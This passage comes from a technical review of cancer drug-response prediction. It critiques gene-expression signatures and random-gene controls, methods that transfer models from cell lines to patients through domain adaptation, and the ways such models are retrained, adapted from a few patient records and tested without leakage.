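For complete response, the gap between favourable and unfavourable scores was nearly the same on GC and ddMVAC. For downstaging, it was larger among patients who never received gemcitabine. The two interaction tests for each score gave P values from 0.43 to 0.88. There is therefore no evidence here that the score could help a doctor choose between the two regimens, though the trial had little power to detect an interaction.

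The GC score may instead have detected sensitivity to cisplatin, which both regimens contain, or tumours that would have done well without chemotherapy. In an earlier SWOG trial, 15% of patients who had surgery without chemotherapy had no cancer left in the bladder, probably because the biopsy had removed it all. S1314 had no arm without chemotherapy, so it can't separate these explanations.

The S1314 results were much worse than earlier ones. In two earlier groups of patients, a COXEN predictor for MVAC had a sensitivity of 83% (the share of responders it labelled favourable) and a specificity of 64% (the share of non-responders it labelled unfavourable). In S1314, the MVAC score labelled only 10 of the 27 complete responders on ddMVAC favourable, a sensitivity of 37%. It labelled 35% of all patients in that arm favourable, so random labelling at the same rate would have done about as well.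 SWOG had warned in the protocol that the earlier figures could be too optimistic because of overfitting, and that the trial would use a different predictor.

Measurement error was another problem. The laboratory ran samples from seven patients twice, in separate batches. This gave one pair of labels per patient for each of the two scores, and 4 of the 14 pairs did not match. Seven patients are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but a rate close to this high would hide much of any real association. It would also make the test hard to justify for an individual patient, whose label might change if the laboratory repeated the test.

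Flaig, Tangen and colleagues (2023) later reported the patients' survival. Neither score was significantly associated with survival within its own arm. With the arms combined, patients with a favourable GC score had a hazard ratio of 0.45 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.99). It is unclear from the published abstract whether this ratio is for death from any cause or for a broader measure that also counts progression, recurrence and a decision not to have surgery. Flaig and colleagues conclude that the score has prognostic value for patients on cisplatin-based treatment. That would be unsurprising, since the developers fitted the score to survival, but the result is weak support because the interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference in risk.

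### A signature of wound healing

Some laboratory signatures are unrelated to drugs. Researchers change something in cultured cells, record which genes respond, and check whether the same genes are active in the tumours of patients who die sooner. If so, they often conclude that the process they studied helps drive the cancer.

In an influential 2004 paper, *Gene Expression Signature of Fibroblast Serum Response Predicts Human Cancer Progression*, Chang, Sneddon and colleagues grew fibroblasts from ten parts of the body with either a lot of serum or very little. Serum is the fluid left when blood clots, and cells in the body are exposed to it only at an injury, so the team used the response to it as a model of wound healing. In most of the fibroblasts, 677 genes responded in the same way. Serum also makes cells divide, so the team removed 165 genes whose activity rises and falls with the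 cell cycle, leaving a signature of 512 genes.

In published data on tumours, these genes tended to switch on or off together, which divided patients into an "activated" and a "quiescent" group. Among 51 women with locally advanced breast cancer, those with activated tumours were more likely to develop metastases (P = 0.013) and to die (P = 0.041). Among 78 women with early breast cancer, those with an activated signature had 3.3 times the risk of metastasis within five years, after allowing for other risk factors. The activated signature was also associated with shorter survival in two groups of lung cancer patients and one group of stomach cancer patients, but not in patients with lymphoma or two kinds of brain tumour.

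A signature from healthy cells grown in a dish predicted outcomes in several groups of patients without any training on those outcomes. However, it was not a locked model, because Chang and colleagues sorted the tumours by comparing them with others in the same dataset. A patient's label therefore depended on who else was in the study.

They also considered two other explanations. One was that some biopsies contained more fibroblasts, but the genes most typical of fibroblasts did not predict outcome. The other was cell division. Classifying the locally advanced breast cancers by cell-cycle genes alone gave a P value of 0.08. They took this as a sign that division did not explain the result, but with so few patients, 0.08 is hardly different from 0.041.

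### Random genes also predict survival

Seven years later, in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested how surprising such results are. They used data on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and began with three signatures that should have no bearing on breast cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice, and differences between skin fibroblasts from different parts of the body. All three were significantly associated with survival.

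Venet and colleagues then generated random gene sets of the same sizes as 1,890 published sets from all areas of biomedicine. Of these random sets, 77% were associated with survival at P < 0.05, though only 5% would be expected by chance. Among random sets with more than 100 genes, the share was over 90%. They also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same size. Only about 40% of the signatures were more strongly associated with survival than at least 95% of the random sets, and 11 were more weakly associated than the median random set.

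The explanation is proliferation, or how fast the cancer cells are dividing. Patients with fast-dividing breast tumours tend to die sooner, and division affects a large number of genes. To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues found the 131 genes whose activity in normal tissues most closely followed PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. Each tumour's proliferation index was the median activity of these genes. In the Dutch patients, 58% of the genes measured were significantly correlated with the index.

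A large random set can track proliferation well even if each of its genes does so poorly. Suppose every gene has a correlation of r = 0.2 with proliferation, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. The average of n such genes has a correlation with proliferation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

which is 0.2 for one gene, 0.54 for ten and 0.90 for a hundred. The noise cancels out and the shared signal remains. Real genes are messier, since some fall as proliferation rises and their noise is not independent, but this is why bigger random sets predict better.

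Venet and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting from each gene's activity the part that the index accounted for. The published signatures then lost most of their association with survival, although a few remained strong. Subtracting a shuffled index did not change the associations. Across the 47 signatures, those that followed the index more closely had higher hazard ratios (R² = 0.9).

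This undermines the precaution that Chang and colleagues took, because deleting known cell-cycle genes leaves thousands of others that carry the same information. When Venet and colleagues deleted such genes from a stem-cell signature, the rest of the signature still tracked proliferation far more closely than most genes do. The wound signature may contain information beyond proliferation, but its link with survival in breast cancer is poor evidence that wound healing drives the disease.

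### Replies to the random-gene result

Researchers who work on signatures have raised reasonable objections. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends one such signature, points out that a biological signature has a direction, with high activity meaning a worse outcome, whereas Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction. Requiring the right direction would halve the random successes from 77% to about 38%, still far above the 2.5% expected by chance.

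The paper's other objection is that a signature has to work in several groups of patients, and the three odd signatures were tested in only one. This is a good rule because it catches signatures that fit the noise in one dataset. It helps less with signatures that track proliferation, a real signal that carries over between groups of patients. Venet and colleagues found that 45% to 52% of the 1,890 published gene sets were still associated with outcome in a second group of breast cancer patients, depending on whether the outcome was relapse or death.

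The problem is probably smaller in some other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports testing more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those was validated in a fourth. This test is much stricter than a single P value in one group, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 77%. Even within breast cancer, proliferation matters mainly in tumours with oestrogen receptors. Venet and colleagues note that in tumours without them, immune genes carry separate information about prognosis.

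A clear gap between two survival curves shows only that a signature is associated with survival in patients like those studied, on the treatments they received. In breast cancer, the signature often reflects how fast tumour cells divide, which pathologists already assess under the microscope. A signature should predict survival better than random gene sets of the same size before it is used as evidence about a particular biological process. It can support a choice between drugs only if a randomised trial shows that the difference in outcome between those drugs depends on the signature (a treatment interaction).

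A purely prognostic signature can still help decide whether treatment is worthwhile, whatever biology lies behind it. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of deaths in every group of patients. It would lower a 40% risk of dying to 30%, which may justify severe side effects, but it would lower a 4% risk only to 3%, and many patients at that risk might reasonably decline it.

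## Matching cell-line and tumour data without patient outcomes

Few TCGA patients have usable drug-response records, so many teams use the tumour profiles without the outcomes. They transform cell-line and tumour data until the two look alike, train a model on the cell lines' drug responses, and apply it to patients. Machine-learning researchers call this unsupervised domain adaptation, or alignment.

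Alignment can remove differences between instruments and laboratories. But a reading can mean something different in patients, as in the stroma example, and profiles without outcomes may not show this. In recent tests on nine drugs, the best models that used alignment reached average ROC AUCs of 0.62 to 0.67 in the papers that introduced them, and it isn't clear how much of that came from alignment.

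### Batch correction and shared directions

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic designed ComBat in 2007 to combine gene-expression data from different batches. For each gene, it estimates how much each batch's average and spread differ from the rest, and removes the difference. Estimates from small batches are noisy, so ComBat pulls each gene's correction towards the typical correction across all genes. Suppose a gene averages 6 in cell lines with a standard deviation of 1, and 8 in tumours with a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring the pull towards the typical correction, a tumour reading of 10, which is one standard deviation above the tumour average, becomes 7 on the cell-line scale.

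When a model's prediction is a weighted sum of gene readings, as in ridge regression, and all the patients are in one batch, correcting each gene's average shifts every patient's prediction by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, if ComBat subtracts 2 from every patient's reading of a gene with a weight of 0.3, every prediction falls by 0.6. The ROC AUC can therefore change only through the correction to each gene's spread. Matching every gene's average also makes the average predicted IC50 the same in patients as in cell lines, even if the patients' tumours are more resistant.

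ComBat corrects one gene at a time, so it doesn't remove differences in how genes vary together. This may be why tumours and cell lines still formed separate clusters after Warren and colleagues applied it.

*PRECISE* (Mourragui, Loog and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for patterns of gene expression that vary in both cell lines and tumours. It first finds the main directions of variation in each separately, where a direction is a set of gene weights. It then pairs the most similar directions and drops the rest. For example, if a cell-line direction gives two genes weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and a tumour direction gives them 0.6 and 0.8, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A similarity of 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so PRECISE keeps this pair. For each remaining pair, it picks a compromise direction along which cell lines and tumours have similar distributions. A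 regression then predicts drug response from a sample's position along these compromise directions.

Keeping only the directions shared by cell lines and tumours removes patterns that vary only in tumours, including many from stroma. It also assumes that a given position along a shared direction means the same drug response in a patient as in a cell line, in other words, that only covariate shift remains. PRECISE recovered known links between molecular markers and drugs in tumours, so the assumption is at least roughly right for some targeted drugs.

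Mourragui, Loog and colleagues (2020) report in *PRECISE+ predicts drug response in patients by non-linear subspace-based transfer* that a nonlinear version did better than competing methods for five drugs in TCGA. Its predictions were also significantly associated with clinical response to four drugs in 226 metastatic tumours from a Dutch collection. The metastatic test is valuable because most other methods have been tried only on TCGA, whose tumours are mainly primary. But with 226 tumours for four drugs, the estimate for any one drug must be imprecise.

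Sung et al., in *Transferring Preclinical Drug Response to Patient via Tumor Heterogeneity-Aware Alignment*, represent each patient's tumour as a weighted mixture of cell lines. This suits a tumour made of several kinds of cancer cell, but works less well for stroma because the cell lines contain none.

### Adversarial networks and autoencoders

Neural networks can learn the transformation and the response model together. In adversarial training, one network, the encoder, turns each gene-expression profile into a shorter list of features. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from those features whether the sample was a cell line or a tumour. A third predicts drug response. Liu and Li, in *Knowledge-Guided Domain Adaptation Model for Transferring Drug Response Prediction*, presented such a model, TransDRP, at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2025. The core of its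 loss has two parts:

encoder's loss = response error on cell lines − discriminator's error

The discriminator's error on a sample is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct domain. The error is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this error and the encoder to raise it, until the features of cell lines and tumours are hard to tell apart. The first part of the loss stops the encoder from doing this by discarding all the information in the profiles. Only the second part uses patients' profiles, and neither part uses their outcomes.

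TransDRP adds a local alignment for each cancer type, because a general match could just as well pair lung tumours with breast cell lines. For example, it pulls a lung tumour towards the average lung cell line and away from the average tumours of other types.

CODE-AE, which He, Liu and colleagues published in 2022, separates the signals that cell lines and tumours share from those specific to each before matching the data. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One encoder handles all samples and captures the shared signals, while cell lines and tumours each also have a private encoder for their own signals. Training penalises poor reconstruction and overlap between the shared and private features. The response model uses only the shared features, which the adversarial version of CODE-AE also aligns as described above.

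If stroma makes a tumour resistant, a method like this tends to put the relevant signal in the private part and leave it out of the forecast. Kuang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TMEDRP*, tried to keep that signal. They build a separate set of features from 574 genes in pathways linked to the tumour's surroundings, and add a prediction based on those features to the usual one. But all the response labels come from cell lines, so the model can learn how a cancer cell's own activity in those genes relates to drug response, but not how the same activity in nearby fibroblasts does.

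TMEDRP is meant to fill this gap using unlabelled tumours. It makes two predictions for each tumour, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. Training makes the model more confident about a tumour when the two predictions agree and less confident when they differ. This favours stable predictions, which may still be wrong.

### Training for unseen domains

The methods above need tumour profiles from the target domain during training, but a hospital may want predictions for patients whose tumours nobody has profiled yet. Velodrome, which Sharifi-Noghabi, Harjandi and colleagues published in 2021, trains on labelled cell lines and unlabelled tumours but is designed to work on patients from outside the training data. Its loss penalises errors in predicted response, differences between the features of cell lines and tumours, and disagreement between separate predictors about the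 same tumour. As with TMEDRP, agreement does not prove accuracy, because predictors trained on cell lines can make the same mistake.

In *FourierDrug*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on cell lines and treated each cancer type as a separate domain. They trained the encoder against a discriminator that predicts the cancer type, so that the encoder learns features that work across types. A Fourier transform then re-expresses these features as a sum of waves, and another part of the loss pulls drug-sensitive lines together and away from resistant ones. It doesn't pull resistant lines together, because cells can become resistant in many ways.

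Song and colleagues tested FourierDrug's predictions for four drugs on TCGA patients who had each received only one drug. FourierDrug did better than all 12 alternatives, including an elastic net, for fluorouracil, gemcitabine and temozolomide. For cisplatin, it did slightly worse than two adversarial methods, one of them CODE-AE.

Song and colleagues chose the model's input genes partly from the expression profiles of the patients used to test it, so the test was not fully blind. A new group of patients could require a new set of genes and a new model. They describe the inputs as 3,000 "differentially expressed" genes with P values of 0.05 or less, which implies a comparison between two groups, but they don't name the groups. Comparing responders with non-responders would leak the outcomes, but they rule this out by stating that they chose genes only by how much each one varied.

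### Why a perfect match can fail

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a transferred model can do:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

Error here means the share of cases a model classifies wrongly. The divergence is the largest difference between the source and target domains in how often two predictors of the type in use disagree, taken over all pairs of such predictors. λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single predictor of that type can achieve.

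The proof compares the model with the joint predictor, which is the predictor that achieves λ. The model can be wrong about a patient only if the joint predictor is wrong about that patient or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on patients is at most their rate on cell lines plus the divergence. They disagree about a cell line only if one of them is wrong about it. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

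Cell-line results and unlabelled tumours are enough to estimate the first two terms, but λ depends on patients' outcomes. Alignment reduces the divergence but can raise λ, and nothing in the training data would show the increase.

In an extreme example with one gene, half of the cell lines and half of the patients respond.

| Group | Original reading | Reading after subtracting 5 from patients |
|---|---|---|
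| Cell lines that respond | 2 | 2 |
| Cell lines that don't | 0 | 0 |
| Patients who respond | 5 | 0 |
| Patients who don't | 7 | 2 |

After the subtraction, half the readings in each domain are 0 and half are 2, so no discriminator could tell the domains apart better than chance. A model that predicts response from a reading of 2 is right about every cell line and wrong about every patient. The source error and the divergence are both 0, but λ is 1, because any rule based on the aligned readings that lowers the error in one domain raises it by the same amount in the other. Before alignment, λ was 0, because the rule that readings between 1 and 6 indicate response would have been right for every cell line and patient.

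Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) used a continuous version of this example in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They also proved that matching has a cost whenever the outcome is more common in one domain than the other:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (dY − dZ)²

dY is the distance between the two domains' outcome rates, and dZ is the distance between their features, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The result applies when dY is at least as large as dZ.

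A perfect match between cell-line and patient features sets a stronger limit, because a model must then label the same share of both groups as responders. If 50% of cell lines respond but only 14% of patients do, the model's error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 36 percentage points. A model that labels 50% of each group as responders is wrong about at least 36% of patients, and lowering that share to 14% shifts the minimum error to the cell lines.

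A separate cut-off for patients can sometimes avoid this problem, and the ranking may be unaffected. But if responders and non-responders form two distinct clusters, a perfect match places 50 of every 100 patients with the responding cell lines, although only 14 respond, so at least 36 non-responders end up in the wrong cluster. If the model can't distinguish patients within a cluster, its ROC AUC is at most 0.79, even if the original readings separated responders from non-responders perfectly.

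### Three models, nine drugs

Three recent papers tested aligned models on what appear to be the same patients. The first was by Liu and Li, and the third was the TMEDRP paper. The second, *Multi-Level Domain Adaptation and Contrastive Domain Isolation with Bilinear Fusion*, was by Bai, Lv and colleagues and appeared at the same conference as Liu and Li's, a year later. Its model, MACB-DRP, aligns the data by tissue, then by drug, then by individual sample. The models in all three papers trained on 1,517 cell lines, with drug responses from GDSC, and 9,808 unlabelled TCGA tumours. The test data were 1,186 TCGA response records for nine chemotherapy drugs: cisplatin, cyclophosphamide, docetaxel, doxorubicin, etoposide, fluorouracil, gemcitabine, paclitaxel and temozolomide.

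Each paper reran some of the earlier models. The table gives the average ROC AUC over the nine drugs.

| Model | Reported by Liu and Li | Reported by Bai and colleagues | Reported by Kuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransDRP | 0.665 | 0.619 | 0.546 |
| MACB-DRP | | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| TMEDRP | | | 0.616 |
| Velodrome | | | 0.517 |
| CODE-AE | | 0.491 | 0.494 |

In each paper, the new model scores highest. TransDRP's score falls by 0.12 from its own paper to the third, which is more than the lead of either later model. MACB-DRP's score falls by nearly 0.10 from its own paper to the third. TMEDRP's score of 0.616 is about the same as TransDRP's in the second paper and well below TransDRP's in the first. Nobody outside the TMEDRP team has yet rerun TMEDRP in this series. Given the drops for the two earlier models, its score would probably fall too if someone did.

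With about 130 records per drug, the ROC AUC for a single drug is uncertain by roughly ±0.1. Averaging over nine drugs reduces this uncertainty, so average scores above 0.6 are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But CODE-AE did no better than chance in two separate reruns.

The results look weaker at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, where TMEDRP was right 70% of the time and TransDRP 47%. On average about 67% of the patients responded, judging by the precision of the models that did no better than guessing, so labelling everyone a responder would be right about that often. The cell-line labels came from splitting each drug's IC50s at their average, which makes about half of the lines "sensitive", so a cut-off learned from them doesn't suit these patients.

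The models may also rank patients partly by identifying cancer types that usually respond, which was a problem in earlier TCGA tests. TransDRP and MACB-DRP both use cancer type in training. Without its tissue classifier, MACB-DRP's ROC AUC fell from 0.632 to 0.573.

Kuang and colleagues ran one test that avoids this problem, on a separate group of people who all had Burkitt lymphoma. TMEDRP ranked responders better than the models it could be compared with, for both cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin. Doctors usually give these drugs together for this disease, so the two results probably aren't independent.

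The team also ranked 856 breast cancer patients by their predicted response to cyclophosphamide. The fifth predicted to respond best had about half the hazard of the fifth predicted to respond worst (hazard ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.91). This is weak evidence about response to cyclophosphamide, because the team didn't restrict the comparison to patients who had taken it. Tumours with favourable predictions had higher activity of *FOXA1* and *SLC7A8*, genes associated with less aggressive breast cancers, so the gap may only reflect how aggressive the tumours were.

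### What alignment costs on cell lines

In *TRACER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much aligning cell lines with tumours interferes with learning to predict drug response. Their model matches cell lines to TCGA tumours with the same cancer type, similar mutations or similar pathway activity. At each training step, they compared two updates to the encoder, one that would reduce the response error and one that would improve the match. The two updates pointed in partly opposite directions in 62% of steps, only moderately more than the 50% expected if the two goals were unrelated.

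When the updates conflict, TRACER removes the conflicting part of the alignment update. Suppose the response update is (1, 0) and the alignment update is (−0.5, 1). The −0.5 would undo half the progress on drug response, so TRACER changes the alignment update to (0, 1).

Alignment barely changed TRACER's accuracy on cell lines held out of training. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.5125 with the measured responses, compared with 0.5179 without alignment. Training on both goals from the start, without this protection, lowered the correlation by about 13%.

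Alignment also raised the average similarity between a tumour and its five closest cell lines, from 0.309 to 0.425 for a group of cancer-related pathways, in tumours that Wang and colleagues had kept out of the alignment. But as they point out, they had trained the model partly to match pathway activity, so some improvement was to be expected. They did not test TRACER on patients' outcomes.

### Does alignment help?

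The case for alignment is that it draws on thousands of tumour profiles that would otherwise go unused, and that removing purely technical differences, such as those between instruments, doesn't require patient outcomes.

The most direct evidence comes from removing alignment and testing the same model on patients. Without its adversarial loss, TransDRP's average ROC AUC fell from 0.665 to 0.594, and MACB-DRP's from 0.632 to 0.568. These sizeable drops probably overstate alignment's benefit. Teams normally tune a model with all its parts, so removing one without retuning tends to lower its performance. In Liu and Li's formulas, the adversarial loss also includes the response error on cell lines. If they removed the whole term, the model also lost some of its training on drug response.

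They also tested four neural networks without alignment, which scored about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the aligned models. None of the three papers compares its model with ComBat followed by ridge regression, the method Geeleher and colleagues used in 2014. That comparison is needed because a well-tuned random forest beat more complex networks on cell lines in DrEval. So far the evidence suggests that alignment helps these networks, but not that they beat a simple model with batch correction.

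Using the test patients' outcomes to choose a model's settings would also be leakage. Kuang and colleagues state that they kept outcomes out of both training and tuning. Liu and Li say that they didn't use outcomes in training, which doesn't rule out using them to choose settings. TRACER used no patient outcomes, so it can't have this problem.

Bai and colleagues appear to have used patient scores to tune their model, MACB-DRP. In the last stage of training, the model pulls each cell line towards its K most similar tumours. They tried the odd values of K from 1 to 15 and kept 7, which had the best overall score, 0.6786, the same figure they report as the final result on patients. Performance changed little with K, so choosing it this way probably inflated the result only slightly, but MACB-DRP's lead over TransDRP was only 0.013. If chance moved each of the eight scores independently by about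 0.01, the best of them would be about 0.014 too high on average.

A team probably cannot choose the strength of alignment well without patient outcomes. Accuracy on cell lines is a poor guide, since in the TRACER experiments it was highest with no alignment. The quality of the match is also a poor guide, because it is highest with the strongest alignment, whether or not responders are matched with responders. The swapped example would have no errors on cell lines and a perfect match, but the outcomes of a handful of patients would show that it was wrong.

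## Retraining on patients

Detecting or correcting concept shift requires target patients with known outcomes, because two groups of patients can have identical measurements and still respond at different rates. In the swapped example, a handful of these patients would be enough to show that the model is wrong, because it is wrong about all of them. Real errors are usually smaller and take more patients to find.

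In the stroma example, the cell-line model predicts an 80% chance of response for every patient with a high reading, but the true figure is 35%. Suppose a hospital follows 100 patients. Of the 40 with a high reading, 14 respond, so the 95% interval for their response rate is about 22% to 50%, which rules out 80%. Of the 60 with a low reading, 12 respond, with an interval of 12% to 32%. The label-shift correction predicted 58% and 8% for these two groups. Both predictions fall outside the intervals, so the data rule out the correction too.

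Four patients with a high reading would be too few to show whether the model's predicted response rate is wrong. If two of them responded, the confidence interval would run from 15% to 85%, which includes both the true rate and the predicted one.

### How much to retrain

Retraining means re-estimating some or all of a model's parameters from target patients with known outcomes. The lightest forms, often called recalibration, keep the cell-line model and adjust only its output:

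logit p = a + b × (old score)

Here p is the new forecast, logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and the old score is the cell-line model's forecast on the logit scale. The intercept a moves every forecast up or down, and the slope b makes forecasts more or less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 1, the forecasts stay the same. The old score can also be a predicted ln IC50, which the formula turns into a probability. The slope should then be negative, because a lower IC50 means a more sensitive tumour.

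In the stroma example, the old score is 1.39 for a high reading and −1.39 for a low one. Fitting the formula to the 100 patients gives these forecasts:

| Re-estimated | a | b | Forecast, high reading | Forecast, low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Intercept | −1.20 | 1 | 55% | 7% |
| Intercept and slope | −1.00 | 0.28 | 35% | 20% |

A new intercept corrects the overall response rate but still greatly exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Adding a new slope corrects both forecasts, but only because this model has a single gene. Suppose instead that the old score is the sum of readings for two genes. Gene A's reading comes from cancer cells and still predicts response in patients, while gene B's comes from stroma and predicts nothing. A patient with readings of 1 for A and 0 for B has the same score as a patient with 0 for A and 1 for B, so they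 get the same forecast whatever the new intercept and slope are. A positive slope also leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the ROC AUC, unchanged.

Separating those two patients requires new weights for the genes. To avoid throwing away what the cell lines taught the model, one can penalise changes to the old weights by minimising

(prediction error on patients) + λ × (sum of squared changes in the weights)

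A large λ keeps the model close to the original, and a λ of zero fits it to the patient data alone. Fine-tuning a neural network is similar in that it continues training the cell-line model on patient data, usually for a few small steps and often with some layers frozen. The most drastic option is to ignore the cell lines and train a new model only on patients.

Retraining requires more patients when more parameters have to be estimated from their data. A crude rule of thumb for logistic regression is ten patients with the rarer outcome per coefficient. If 26% of patients respond, that means about 40 patients in total per coefficient.

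| Re-estimated | What it can correct | Patients needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | The overall response rate | 40 |
| Intercept and slope | Forecasts that are also too extreme or too cautious | 80 |
| Weights of 5 genes | Genes whose meaning has changed | 200 |
| Weights of 50 genes | The same, for a larger panel | 2,000 |
| Fine-tuned network | The same, and combinations of genes | Depends on how much of it can change |
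| New model from patients alone | Anything the inputs can capture | 200 to 2,000 for 5 to 50 genes |

The patient numbers for fitting new weights assume no penalty. A penalty that keeps the new weights close to the old ones reduces the number of patients needed, provided the old weights were roughly right. A published response rate can replace patient records when re-estimating the intercept, as in the label-shift correction.

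Even 80 patients may be too few to make a model useful. With the 100 patients in the stroma example, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.05 to 0.60. This excludes 1, so the old forecasts are too extreme, but it includes 0, so the gene may not predict response in patients at all. It generally takes fewer patients to show that a model's extreme forecasts are wrong than to show that a weak model is worth using.

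### Training on cell lines and patients together

A model can also be trained on cell lines and patients together from the start, rather than adjusted afterwards. In *Using cell line and patient samples to improve predictions*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2015) compared this approach with training on either kind of data alone, using 21 classification models and four drugs with clinical trial data: bortezomib, erlotinib, docetaxel and epirubicin. Models trained on both consistently beat those trained on cell lines alone. They were also more accurate than models trained only on patients, and needed substantially fewer patients.

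This supports retraining cell-line models on patients, since patient data add something that cell lines lack and cell-line data reduce the number of patients required. Some of the comparisons must be imprecise, however. The public trials of docetaxel and erlotinib that Geeleher and colleagues found a year earlier had only 24 and 25 patients.

The modeller chooses how much weight to give patients in such a mixture. If each of 700 cell lines and 24 patients counts equally, the cell lines make up 97% of the training data and the patients barely affect the result. Counting each patient ten times raises their share to about a quarter, but makes the model more sensitive to chance differences among those 24 people.

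### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot adaptation tries to get by with a handful of labelled target cases. The best-known example in this field is TCRP, a neural network from Ma, Fong and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot learning creates predictive models of drug response*. According to a review, *Machine learning applications for therapeutic tasks with genomics data*, it uses model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to adapt. A later model, metaDRP, applies the same technique to GDSC as follows:

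1. Pick a task, such as one drug in lung cancer lines, and draw 30 results from it.
2. Starting from a shared set of parameters, take a few small steps that reduce the error on 10 of the results.
3. Measure the adjusted model's error on the other 20.
4. Change the shared starting parameters so that this error would have been lower, then repeat with other tasks.

Meta-learning searches for parameters that can be quickly adapted into a good model for a new task using only a few examples, whereas ordinary training searches for parameters that work well on average. But meta-learning can only be trained on the available tasks, and moving from lung to breast cell lines is a much smaller change than moving from cell lines to patients.

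Ma and colleagues found that TCRP adapted quickly to new tissue types, to tumour cells taken from patients, and to xenografts. The tumour cells and xenografts are closer than an old cell line to a patient undergoing treatment, but they are still laboratory substitutes. Yu and colleagues (2023), none of whom had worked on the original study, then tested TCRP on new data in *Reusability report*. *Assessing Reusability of Deep Learning-Based Monotherapy Drug Response Prediction Models* (2024) reports that these data included clinical trials as well as other cell lines and xenografts, and describes their conclusion as a success for the method. Such independent tests are rare in the field, and this one makes TCRP more credible than most of its competitors.

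The evidence for metaDRP is weaker than it looks. *Fast-adapting graph neural network with prior knowledge for drug response prediction* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 75 drugs in 20 tumor models grown from patients' breast cancers. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured responses was 0.38 without any examples from these tumor models and 0.54 with five examples per drug.

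Both figures pool all 75 drugs, so differences between the drugs' average effects can inflate them, as they do on cell lines. From five results for a drug, the model can learn roughly how strong that drug is in the new test, which raises the pooled correlation even if the model can't tell one tumour from another. When Guo and colleagues looked at each drug separately, predictions improved for 45 of the 75. If the examples made no difference, about 37 would improve by chance, and 45 or more would improve roughly 5% of the time. Only seven drugs had a correlation above 0.5. The five examples may have helped the model distinguish tumours, but probably much less than the rise from 0.38 to 0.54 suggests.

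Guo and colleagues also applied metaDRP to TCGA patients. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the ROC AUC for six of nine drugs, close to what chance would produce. They describe the examples as preclinical samples, so this wasn't retraining on patients.

### Twenty patient records

In *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors* (March 2026), Jimenez Cortes, Lalanda and Vega tested few-shot adaptation on patient data. They trained their model, STaR-DR, in three stages. First, autoencoders learned to compress cell-line profiles and drug descriptions without using any drug responses. The model then learned from 28,833 labelled pairs of cell lines and drugs. Finally, they adapted it to TCGA using a small number of patient records, keeping the part that represents drugs fixed to limit overfitting.

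Without patient records, STaR-DR and a comparison model with the same structure that had skipped the first stage both predicted patients' responses poorly. Both improved steadily as the number of patient records grew, but STaR-DR was ahead throughout and was already much better with 20 records. The two models had performed about equally on cell lines, so nobody could have used those scores to choose the better one for patients.

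Each record pairs a patient with a drug, and the 714 patients had 2,485 records, or about 3.5 each. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues don't mention keeping each patient's records together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the model could be retrained on a patient's result for one drug and tested on the same patient's result for another, often from the same course of treatment. Such leakage can't explain much of the gain from 20 records, because they come from at most 20 patients, whose other records would make up only a few percent of the test set. Leakage could matter more with 400 randomly chosen records, which would include nearly half of the patients.

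There are two stronger reasons for caution. The scores pool 32 drugs and many cancer types, so the model may have learned mainly which cancers and drugs usually have good results. The model had also trained on mutations, but the TCGA data contained no mutation data. The team filled missing values with zeros, so every patient would have looked free of mutations. This mismatch, rather than biology, may explain some of the poor initial performance and some of the rapid improvement. The result still suggests that a few patient records can repair a badly mismatched model. Finding out whether they help a doctor would require repeating the test within single drugs and cancer types, with each patient's records kept together.

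### Outcomes that enter the test

Patient outcomes improve a model only if the patients who supply them are not also the test. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Feature selection translates drug response predictors from cell lines to patients*, present a method called LogitDA, which uses outcomes to choose genes:

1. For each gene, compare the readings of sensitive cell lines with those of responding patients, and the readings of resistant lines with those of non-responding patients. Keep the gene only if both pairs look alike.
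2. From the remaining genes, take up to 1,000 that differ most between sensitive and resistant cell lines.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the cell lines, using between 50 and 650 of the best genes.

Step 1 is a sensible search for genes whose P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, which would leave label shift as the only problem. But Yuan and colleagues state openly that they took the outcomes for this step from the same patients and xenografts on which they then tested the model. Across ten test sets, the average ROC AUC was 0.79 with step 1 and 0.55 without it.

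Using the test outcomes to choose genes is a form of leakage, because the selection tends to keep useless genes that happen to fit those outcomes. LogitDA scored a perfect 1.00 on one of the ten test sets, which had just three responders and 18 non-responders.

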